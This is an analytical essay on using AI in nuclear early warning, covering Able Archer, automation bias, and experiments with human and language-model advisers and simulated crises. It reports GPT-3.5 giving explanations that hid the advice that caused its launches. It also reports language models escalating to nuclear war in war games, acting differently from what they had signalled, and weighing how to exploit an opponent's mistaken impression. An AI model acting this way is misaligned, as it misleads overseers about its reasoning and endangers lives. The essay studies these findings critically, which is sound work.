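On 8 or 9 November the KGB told its stations in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, according to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. The report of the alert was wrong. In the same message, the KGB suggested several explanations, including a response to the recent bombing of US Marines in Beirut and the start of a countdown to a nuclear attack, and asked the stations to investigate.

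The Soviet military also reacted. The Advisory Board reports that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air units suspended flights from 4 to 10 November, except for intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

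American intelligence at first doubted that Soviet leaders were really afraid. A CIA analysis of December 1983, summarised by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and expected no military confrontation soon. Two formal estimates in 1984 reached much the same view, partly on the grounds that the Soviet Union had not put all its forces on a war footing.

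The Board rejected that confidence in 1990. It concluded that key Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike and that Washington might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had little doubt that the Able Archer exercise worried the Soviet side, but found it "difficult to gauge" how much, and acknowledged that US intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. When the report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) presented it as showing that the war scare was real.

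Miles accepts that Soviet leaders were anxious but denies that the Able Archer exercise nearly caused a war. He finds no sign in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states that leaders thought the exercise concealed an attack or that they considered striking first. Soviet officials' memoirs describe the shooting down of a Korean airliner that September as the most dangerous moment of the period and do not mention Able Archer. Fischer believes the wider war scare was genuine, but he also thinks the exercise made a bigger impression in the White House than in the Kremlin.

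On present evidence, Miles has the better case about the exercise. Commanders put some air units on alert as a precaution, but they might have done that with much less fear than it would take to plan a first strike. However, the main KGB archives remain closed, and the Board drew on secret reporting that is still partly censored. There is good evidence of a general fear of attack in 1983, but not that war nearly broke out in November.

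### What a modern system would share with RYAN

Some of RYAN's mistakes would be easy to avoid now. The KGB could have learned from a language model that British blood donors are unpaid. A program with years of satellite images could have measured how often a ministry's lights stay on late. Software also has no career incentive to send alarming reports to headquarters.

An AI system can favor evidence of hostile intent even without a motive to do so. Language models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, so a question such as "What signs are there that this exercise conceals an attack?" is likely to produce a list of signs. It would be better to ask also for signs that the exercise is only an exercise. Automated collection can also skew the evidence. If a system points more satellites at suspicious bases and then counts the activity it finds, it will record an increase even if nothing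 at the bases has changed.

RYAN's weights came from one past war, and a modern model would have a similar problem. It could learn from the preparations for many conventional wars, including Russia's build-up before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it would have no examples of preparations for a nuclear attack by one nuclear-armed state on another, because no such attack has ever happened. This distribution shift is harder to correct than the one in missile detection, because physics limits how a new missile can fly, while a government can prepare for war in a way that nobody has tried before.

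The assumption that a stronger adversary is more likely to intend an attack could also persist in a trained model. The model might learn from past wars that states tend to attack when they are stronger, and so raise its estimate of the risk from any rival whose forces were growing. RYAN's designers stated this assumption openly, but in a trained model nobody would have written it down, so analysts would find it harder to notice and question.

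### Prediction and intention

In the influential article *Prediction and Judgment* (*International Security*, 2021/22), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, using data to fill in missing information, from judgement, deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them. AI works best where data is plentiful and people agree on the goal, but in war the data is often scarce or deceptive and the goals are in dispute.

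SIPRI cites a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Working out where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle, because the answer follows from physics and the available measurements. Whether a government has the resolve to carry out a threat is a mystery, because tracking data can't answer that question, no matter how much is collected.

Language models have weakened one part of this argument. Older classifiers needed many labelled examples of what they were meant to predict. A language model in 2026 can draw on what it has learned from histories, memoirs, speeches and military writings. It can compare a leader's latest speech with 20 years of earlier ones in the original language, propose several explanations for a troop movement, and work out what evidence would distinguish them. SIPRI wrote in 2025 that AI lacked the ability to exercise doubt, at least for now. A current model can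 produce the reason Stanislav Petrov had for doubting a missile warning in 1983, which was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. It is much less certain that the model would give that reason the right weight during a real alert.

The best evidence of an adversary's intentions may exist only in a few people's heads, and much of what leaders say in public is meant to influence listeners. The adversary may also have no settled intention. For example, a government that has dispersed its launchers may decide what to do next based on how its rival responds. A forecast of an attack could then help cause it by prompting the rival to raise its own alert level.

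It would also be very hard to check how well a model judged an adversary's intentions. Developers can score forecasts of elections or border clashes because the results soon become known. But historians still disagree about what Soviet leaders believed in November 1983, even after four decades, with several opened archives and many interviews with participants. Without a known correct answer, developers have no label to train or test a model on, even for the most studied case.

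A model might be more useful for setting out possibilities than for choosing between them. The Advisory Board criticised the American estimates of 1984 for defending one strong conclusion. It would have preferred analysts to present three scenarios: that the Soviet fears were propaganda, that they served a power struggle in the Kremlin, or that they were real. Analysts would give each scenario a probability and assess the danger of wrongly rejecting it. A one-line summary would probably leave out the third scenario if it had only a 10 per cent chance of being true, even though ignoring it could have been the most dangerous mistake.

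Software could draft such scenarios in minutes and update them as reports arrived. It could also retain an unpopular scenario after every analyst had dropped it. How much risk to accept based on a 10 per cent chance would still depend on values, and Goldfarb and Lindsay assign that judgment to people.

### How doubts disappear and errors return

Intelligence loses its qualifications as it passes up the chain of command. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that some vehicles are missile launchers, 80 per cent sure that launchers of that type would be carrying nuclear missiles, and 80 per cent sure that the movement is not an exercise. If each probability is conditional on the earlier judgements being correct, the chance that all three are correct is 51 per cent. A summary that left out the analyst's doubts would report that nuclear missiles were being deployed.

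The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts had built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the uncertainty, a fault it called "layering". The public version of the main estimate of Iraq's weapons also left out many of the caveats in the secret version. People did this without AI, but automatic summaries could make the problem worse by adding more steps between the original report and the reader. If a caveat has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 66 per cent chance of surviving four in a row.

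Users can also instruct software to preserve caveats, and it can check each sentence of a summary against the original report, steps that a busy staff officer may skip. The check is most valuable for statements about intention, where a single "possibly" may matter more than any other word in the report.

A related danger is circular confirmation, in which one report arrives by several routes and is mistaken for several independent reports. The literature on Able Archer contains an example. Miles identifies four published works, from 1988 to the mid-1990s, as the main evidence that the exercise nearly caused a nuclear war. All four rest on Gordievsky's recollections. Many later writers relied on them, so the central claim appears in many books but comes from one witness. The KGB message he described is not among the documents he published.

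Gordievsky may have been right. Fischer considers him largely reliable, and other former KGB officers confirmed that RYAN existed. But repeating his account of the exercise added no new evidence. If a report had a likelihood ratio of 10 and a program treated four versions of it as independent, the program would multiply the odds of an attack by 10,000 instead of 10.

Language models create new ways to mistake one source for several. One model might summarise an agent's report and save the summary in a database. A second model, searching for evidence a week later, could retrieve both the report and the summary, which would have different wording and dates. A partner country's model might have drawn on the same agent under another code name. Software that removes identical messages would miss these copies. To identify them, each summary would need a permanent record of the original reports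 behind it, but allies often withhold that information to protect their sources.

Investigators need the same records to trace a mistake after it has done harm. American forces used AI for intelligence and targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, during which a strike hit a school in Minab. The use of AI in the campaign does not by itself show that AI caused the strike. A building can enter a target list because a database is out of date, a person misreads an image, or software misclassifies it. To determine which of these happened, investigators need to know who or what first identified the building as a target, what data that identification was based on, and who checked it afterwards.

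### Forged evidence

Deception has always been part of strategic warning. In 1941 German counterintelligence claimed that the forces building up in the east were preparing to invade Britain and were there to stay out of reach of British bombers. Stalin distrusted secret reports, including intercepted messages, because he thought the enemy could plant them. Fischer describes how this distrust led Stalin to reject true information as well as false, and to ask for indirect signs he thought nobody could fake, such as mutton prices.

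Forgeries can also pass through an intelligence system as ordinary reports. In 2001 and 2002 the CIA circulated reports from a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The reports were based on documents that the International Atomic Energy Agency exposed as forgeries in March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion. For more than a year, most of the people who used the reports had seen only descriptions of the documents. An AI summary also gives its reader only a description. It may describe a forged letter accurately but omit the wrong date or implausible signature that would have shown it was forged.

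False material can reach leaders without passing through an intelligence service. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was false. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an altered video appeared to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real.

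Neither forgery led to a nuclear alert, and governments have other ways to check what a rival has said. The risk is greater for a system that collects public video and text automatically, because a forged speech could affect several stages of the analysis at once. Translation software would translate it accurately, anomaly detection would flag its unusual tone, and the summary would put it near the top. News sites repeating the clip would seem to confirm it. The forgery would only need to deceive people briefly if it appeared while leaders were already deciding how to respond to an alarm.

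Tools that detect forged media help, but they can both accept fakes and reject genuine recordings. Rejecting a genuine video of a leader announcing a ceasefire or making a threat could do as much harm as accepting a fake. Checking where a recording came from is usually more reliable than judging how it looks. For a statement by another head of government, the quickest check may be to telephone and ask.

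## How people and language models respond to machine warnings

A machine warning affects a decision only if somebody believes it. People may follow advice from software when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject it when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. An officer may be prone to both errors, and either one can lead the officer to believe in an attack that is not happening or to overlook a real one.

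| Software reports | What is happening | Officer's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | No attack | Automation bias: accepts the report | Believes a false alarm |
| No attack | Attack | Automation bias: relies on the lack of an alert | Misses an attack |
| Attack | Attack | Algorithm aversion: dismisses the report | Misses an attack |
| No attack | No attack | Algorithm aversion: insists that there is an attack | Raises a false alarm |

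Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call it an error of commission when a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Either error counts as automation bias only if the person had other evidence. An officer who accepts a false infrared warning before radar could have detected a missile has made a mistake, but may have had no way to correct it.

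Telling officers to be more sceptical of a machine will lead them to reject more of its correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice, unless it also helps them recognise when the machine is wrong. Suppose that an officer identifies aircraft correctly 80 per cent of the time and a machine does so 90 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common. They will disagree on 26 aircraft in every 100, and the machine will be right on 18 of those and the officer on eight. An officer who always defers to the machine will follow its wrong advice eight times, while one who never defers will reject its correct advice 18 times.

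Nuclear warning is different, because attacks are so rare. In peacetime, an officer who doubts a lone machine warning is nearly always right.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and Patriot crews shot them down, killing three people.

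Kahn and colleagues trace the crews' trust in the system largely to the Army. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, meaning that Patriot fires unless a person stops it. This had a clear rationale, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. Critics said that training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it.

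In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target. One researcher quoted in the paper concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system". A confirmation step is a real check only if the person has other evidence and enough practice to use it.

The Patriot incidents are a good example of people acting on a machine's error, though excessive trust was only part of the cause. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005 and found a chain of failures, "some human and some machine", that included the displays, the software and the operating procedures. Relying on the system under orders is also different from ignoring training, and better judgement by individual operators would not have corrected the orders.

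### What the displays on the USS Vincennes showed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

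Kahn and colleagues present the downing of the Iran Air flight as the opposite of the Patriot case. They write that Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that account. Aegis accurately tracked a climbing aircraft that was transmitting a code in Mode III, which airliners use and military aircraft can also use. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

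An operator using a separate indicator picked up a reply in Mode II, which Iranian F-14s used. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. The crew themselves identified the track as an F-14 and entered it that way, so the system's data included their mistake from then on.

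The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, but small read-outs on the consoles could, including one directly in front of the officer advising the captain on air threats. When a colleague called out that the aircraft was descending, the officer passed this on without checking the read-out. The airliner was still climbing, and was passing 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. "I reacted to people", the officer told investigators, explaining that these colleagues had been reliable before.

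Investigators never satisfactorily explained the reports of a descent. A medical team suggested that people under stress, already sure they faced an F-14, had rejected data that did not fit. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, instead points to a mix-up over track numbers. The captain asked about the aircraft by its original track number, but the computer had since given the airliner a different number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet, which was descending towards its carrier. If this is right, the captain received an accurate report about the wrong aircraft.

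Senior officers also disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone would have settled the captain's decision. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

Vincennes is therefore a weak example of algorithm aversion. Aegis never advised the crew that the aircraft was an airliner, so they had no such advice to reject. They relied on one another's reports while a small display showed the correct data. This was a problem of attention and screen design as much as of distrust. Crowe recommended studying a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

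A clearer case of misplaced trust in technology occurred aboard a nearby frigate, USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, judged the contact to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and gave off none of an F-14's electronic emissions. According to Cox, Carlson did not transmit this assessment because he assumed that the Aegis radar on Vincennes gave a better picture. A nuclear warning crew could make the same mistake. Radar officers who assume that a fused AI assessment must rest on better information than their own may not report the disagreement that dual phenomenology is meant to reveal.

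### An experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm

An experiment can show how machine advice affects people's decisions by giving it to only some participants, whereas an accident doesn't show what the same people would have done without the machine. *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao's summary of a 2024 undergraduate thesis, describes one such experiment, modelled on Stanislav Petrov's situation in 1983, when a computer reported an attack that other evidence made doubtful.

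The 113 participants faced five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch, and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao controlled its content. For one of these groups, the AI's advice was reliable in all four practice crises. For the other, the AI failed once, rating the risk of a calm situation absurdly high.

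In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Chose to launch in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI reliable in all four practice crises | 31.4% |
| AI failed in one practice crisis | 9.1% |

The AI had used only the 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves. Its practice record of four correct answers in a row was also weak evidence of its accuracy, because at the 95 per cent confidence level that record is compatible with an error rate as high as 53 per cent. Yet people who had seen the record raised their own estimates of the danger and launched more often.

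The AI's risk estimate of 67 per cent may have mattered as much as its recommendation. Across all five crises, participants tended to launch once their own estimate passed about 61 per cent, so anyone who adopted the AI's figure would have exceeded that threshold. A system that gave only a probability might therefore have had a similar effect.

The groups were small. Only group sizes of 34, 35 and 44 fit both the percentages and the total of 113, which would mean that three people launched without AI advice, 11 after reliable advice and four after a failure. With 11 people out of 35, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 48 per cent. The experiment is better evidence that reliable advice increased launches than of the size of the increase.

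Tao acknowledges several other limits. About 68 per cent of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested their response to a bad warning. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot rule out that people would have followed a confident human analyst just as readily. In that case, it measured deference to advice in general rather than to automation in particular.

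Real officers and leaders might rely on a machine less than these participants did, because they would take more care over a real nuclear decision and may be more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they might rely on it more, because stress makes independent thinking harder, they could have years of good experience with the system instead of four practice rounds, and they would be unable to read thousands of indicators themselves. The participants also made the president's decision on their own, whereas a duty officer like Petrov reports a warning to superiors.

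The group that had seen a failure launched about as often as the group with no AI, which suggests that one bad experience can remove misplaced trust. But the advice in the final crisis was wrong, so people who had learned to ignore the AI altogether would have done as well as people who had learned to check it. Researchers would need a final crisis with a correct warning to tell them apart, and those who ignored the AI altogether would then be showing algorithm aversion.

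### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested both human and AI advisers on a much simpler task. It repeats an experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, five of them nuclear-armed (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom). The earlier study found that people with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

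For the new study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds for each. They answered, then in most rounds received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

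The main results cover only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

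The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the denominator includes rounds in which the advice was right. The regression used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice, and its estimates are about twice as high. It also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, so they do not overlap.

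The figures for rejecting right advice should be read with more caution, because they seem to include cadets who were right from the start, received right advice and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, so these cadets would count as having rejected it. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 519 rounds with advice. The results include 516, so the total must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

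If the advice was correct in about half of the 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused correct advice almost nine times in ten. It is much more likely that most of them already agreed with the advice. The figures of 44 and 45 per cent are therefore poor evidence of algorithm aversion, and they give little support to the paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers. A better measure would count only the rounds in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer.

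The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but say that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, when guessing would have given about 50 per cent, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The regression adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had spread rapidly, and the public sample came from nine countries.

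Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, and the public did so only slightly more often for the AI. Much of the apparent deference to machines in Tao's result may therefore be deference to advice in general, at least in this task. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had completed extensive testing, but the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

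### What aircraft recognition can show about nuclear warning

Identifying an aircraft is somewhat like the work of a missile-warning officer, who must also classify an object quickly with help from software, so the cadets' result is mildly encouraging about trained watch crews. It provides little evidence about political leaders, whose decisions are much less similar to this task because they involve another government's intentions and the consequences of nuclear war. Leaders may also never have practised with the software.

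Even watch crews are only loosely comparable to the cadets. Officers confer with one another and with other sites, while the cadets worked alone. A team might catch an error that one person would accept, but it can also spread one, as the Vincennes crew did. The cadets also had nothing at stake except bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course grade.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against independent evidence, much as a second kind of sensor can be used to check a warning. The five harder rounds, which hid one of the three identifying features, were closer to the first minutes of a real alarm, when satellites have detected a launch but radars cannot yet see it. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants could not tell whether the advice was right. That is sensible for measuring bias, but it means the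 measure does not show how people behave at the stage of a nuclear alarm when they depend most on the software.

The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Participants always gave an answer before receiving any advice, so a machine's failure to flag an aircraft could not cause them to overlook it. On a quiet shift, the main risk for a warning officer is overlooking something the machine failed to flag, which could lead to a missed attack.

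Unlike a warning system, the AI in the test also gave wrong advice about half the time, and participants had no long run of successes to teach them to trust it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An officer who has worked for ten years with a warning system that is right nearly every day might therefore defer to it more than the cadets or Tao's participants did, but nobody has measured this.

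### Language models as assessors

A command centre could ask a language model to review a warning, hoping the model would be less credulous than a tired officer. Tao tested this idea by giving the same five crises to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each of the three conditions.

The models estimated a higher risk of a North Korean launch than people did in three of the five crises, using the same indicators. One of the other two crises was so calm that both people and models rated the risk near zero. The higher estimates were not necessarily less accurate, because nobody knows the true probability of a launch in an invented crisis. But a command centre that replaced its human assessors with one of these models would have had a higher estimate of the risk in those three crises without any change in the evidence.

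The models did not discount advice from other software more than people did. In the fifth crisis, neither model launched in any run when it received no AI advice. After consistently reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. GPT-3.5 tended to launch at a risk of about 54 per cent, compared with about 61 per cent for both GPT-4 and people.

GPT-3.5's explanations were misleading too. In five of its nine launches, the explanation omitted the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as alarming. Since the model had never launched on those indicators alone, the advice almost certainly caused these launches. An officer who read the explanations would have thought that a second system had independently confirmed the danger, when GPT-3.5 had only repeated the first system's error.

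Both models are long out of date, and running one model ten times is more like asking one adviser the same question ten times than asking ten advisers. Tao also did not test whether rewording the instructions would change the results. The percentages should not be applied to current models. The test is still useful because it compares a model's answers with and without a false warning rather than relying on the model's own account of its reasoning.

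Other early experiments tested what models would do in a conflict. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified military and diplomatic scenarios. That year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and took little account of differences between opponents.

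### How models read their opponents in Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne of King's College London gave models more opportunity to learn about an opponent. The study ran 21 simulated nuclear crises, lasting 329 turns in total, between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models.

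The models played the leaders of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, then predicted the opponent's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait to see what the other did.

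The models chose from 30 written descriptions of actions. Each action had a score that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Major conventional operations scored 80, nuclear signalling such as alerts 125, limited nuclear use 450, and a threat to destroy the opponent's homeland 850. Payne used the scores to compare each forecast with what the opponent then did.

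| Model | Average error, in points | Overall tendency | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | Almost none (overestimated by 6) | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | Underestimated opponents by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | Overestimated opponents by 55 | 51% | 8% |

Gemini resembles a warning officer who tends to raise false alarms, while GPT-5.2 resembles one who tends to miss attacks, although both received the same kind of information about their opponents. Claude's forecasts were the most accurate on average, but how much an error matters depends on where it falls on the scale. An error of 85 points is larger than the distance between doing nothing and major conventional war, yet it hardly matters near the top of the scale. The forecasts that were at least 200 points too low are more worrying, because an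 error of that size could mean expecting conventional fighting and meeting a nuclear strike.

Some of the worst errors came after the models had correctly described the danger. In one crisis with a 12-turn limit, Claude was winning on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, though it noted that desperation might change that. It forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened all-out nuclear attack and won. In another crisis, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's record of "crying wolf" might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

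In these games the models had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2, but its behaviour changed as a deadline approached. This is another example of distribution shift, in which an opponent's choices changed rather than a missile's engine. A human analyst could have made the same mistake. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

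The models also misread one another's signals. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. When it chose actions near the nuclear threshold, in the middle of the scale, it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 described this as "poor self-calibration", as if Claude could not control its own escalation. Payne regards Claude's behaviour as a deliberate strategy and thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting, by assuming that its opponent valued consistency as it did. The record clearly shows the pattern, but whether it was deliberate is less certain, because the evidence includes Claude's own explanations, and Tao's results show how misleading a model's explanations can be.

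Accidents were another source of error. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance, depending on the risk of miscalculation, of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the model whose action was replaced was told, so its opponent had no direct way to tell whether the more extreme action was deliberate. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. A model could announce that its action had been a mistake, but some instead considered how to exploit the opponent's false impression.

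All-out nuclear war occurred three times. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose it deliberately once. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

These rates are weak evidence of what the models would advise a real government, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game. This problem affects the forecasts less, since a model gained nothing by predicting its opponent wrongly. But the opponents were other language models and no people played for comparison, so the results cannot show whether a model would predict a foreign government's actions better or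 worse than an intelligence analyst does. Payne also warns against treating every pattern as firmly established, because there were only 21 games.

One of the seven scenarios resembled a nuclear warning. The briefing told the model that its opponent was preparing a massive first strike, that intelligence agencies had high confidence in this, and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Playing against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Playing against Gemini, Claude wrote on the fourth turn that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and reduced the pressure. Two games are too few to show whether this difference would recur.

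## Whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide

A correct warning is of little use if it leaves the leader no time to think about it. The time for a decision is whatever remains of the missile's flight after the other steps:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − convening and briefing leaders − carrying out the order

Software can shorten some of these steps. Whether leaders would have more time to decide is disputed, largely because it depends on what governments do with the seconds they save.

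### The time budget

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimates minute by minute what would follow a Russian missile launch. Bruce Blair was an American missile launch officer in the 1970s and later studied nuclear command for decades.

| Step | Minutes after launch | What software could save |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the plume | 0–1 | Seconds at most |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | 1–4 | The part spent processing data |
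| Staff notify the president and connect advisers | 4–9 | Little, since they still have to reach people |
| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 9–10 | Little, though better displays could make it clearer |
| The president deliberates | 10–17 | This is the decision time |
| The president gives the order and the Pentagon sends it | 17–20 | Perhaps some of the formatting and sending |
| Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | Little without removing checks |
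| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | Nothing, because the firing sequence is set in advance |
| Russian warheads begin to land | 27–30 | Nothing |

On these figures, the president has seven minutes to decide, because the steps before the decision take ten minutes and those after it take another ten. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* similarly allows less than a minute for the briefing. According to NTI, new presidents learn at their first nuclear briefing that nobody can cancel a launch order once it is sent, even if the alarm was false.

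The last steps seem especially hard to shorten. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's timetable, the first missiles leave their silos after five minutes, so they would reach high altitude at about the same time. Either four decades of faster computers did little to shorten these steps, or Blair was relying partly on old procedures.

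A missile from a submarine leaves much less time. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* puts the flight to US territory at 30 minutes for a land-based missile and 15 minutes for one from a forward-deployed submarine. Blair's other steps add up to 20 minutes, five more than the submarine missile's flight, even if the president takes no time to decide. Officials would have to skip steps or accept that some weapons would land before they finished. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast to escape detection for their whole flight, which could leave no time at all.

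India and Pakistan are closer still. SIPRI notes that short flight times there leave leaders less time to decide, though the two states' proximity may also make each reluctant to use nuclear weapons whose fallout could drift back over its own territory. Over short distances, a ballistic missile on its most fuel-efficient path takes roughly √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *R* is the distance in metres and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 700 kilometres apart, so a missile would take a little over six minutes, or less on a flatter path. Even if officials there needed only a quarter of the time that Blair allows Americans for the other steps, their leaders would have little more than one minute to decide.

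### What 55 seconds would buy

US warning teams spend three minutes on assessment. Suppose one of those minutes goes on processing satellite data, and new software does this in five seconds, the display limit in the Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 call. If every later step then starts 55 seconds sooner and the deadline for an order stays at 17 minutes, the president has seven minutes and 55 seconds to decide instead of seven minutes, an increase of 13 per cent.

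That is almost as long as the whole briefing. In that time, an adviser speaking at an ordinary pace could say about 140 words. The president could ask whether the radars should have seen the missiles by now and get an answer, or hear from someone who had just joined the call. There would not be enough time to reach a foreign leader, explain the problem and judge whether the reply is honest.

The effect of saving time also depends on which step is shortened. In Blair's timetable, radars detect the missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch. The table below assumes detection at 15 minutes and compares a saving of 55 seconds at three steps.

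| Where the 55 seconds are saved | Time to deliberate | Before radar confirmation | After radar confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 7:00 | 5:00 | 2:00 |
| Processing satellite data | 7:55 | 5:55 | 2:00 |
| Processing radar data | 7:00 | 4:05 | 2:55 |
| Sending the launch order | 7:55 | 5:00 | 2:55 |

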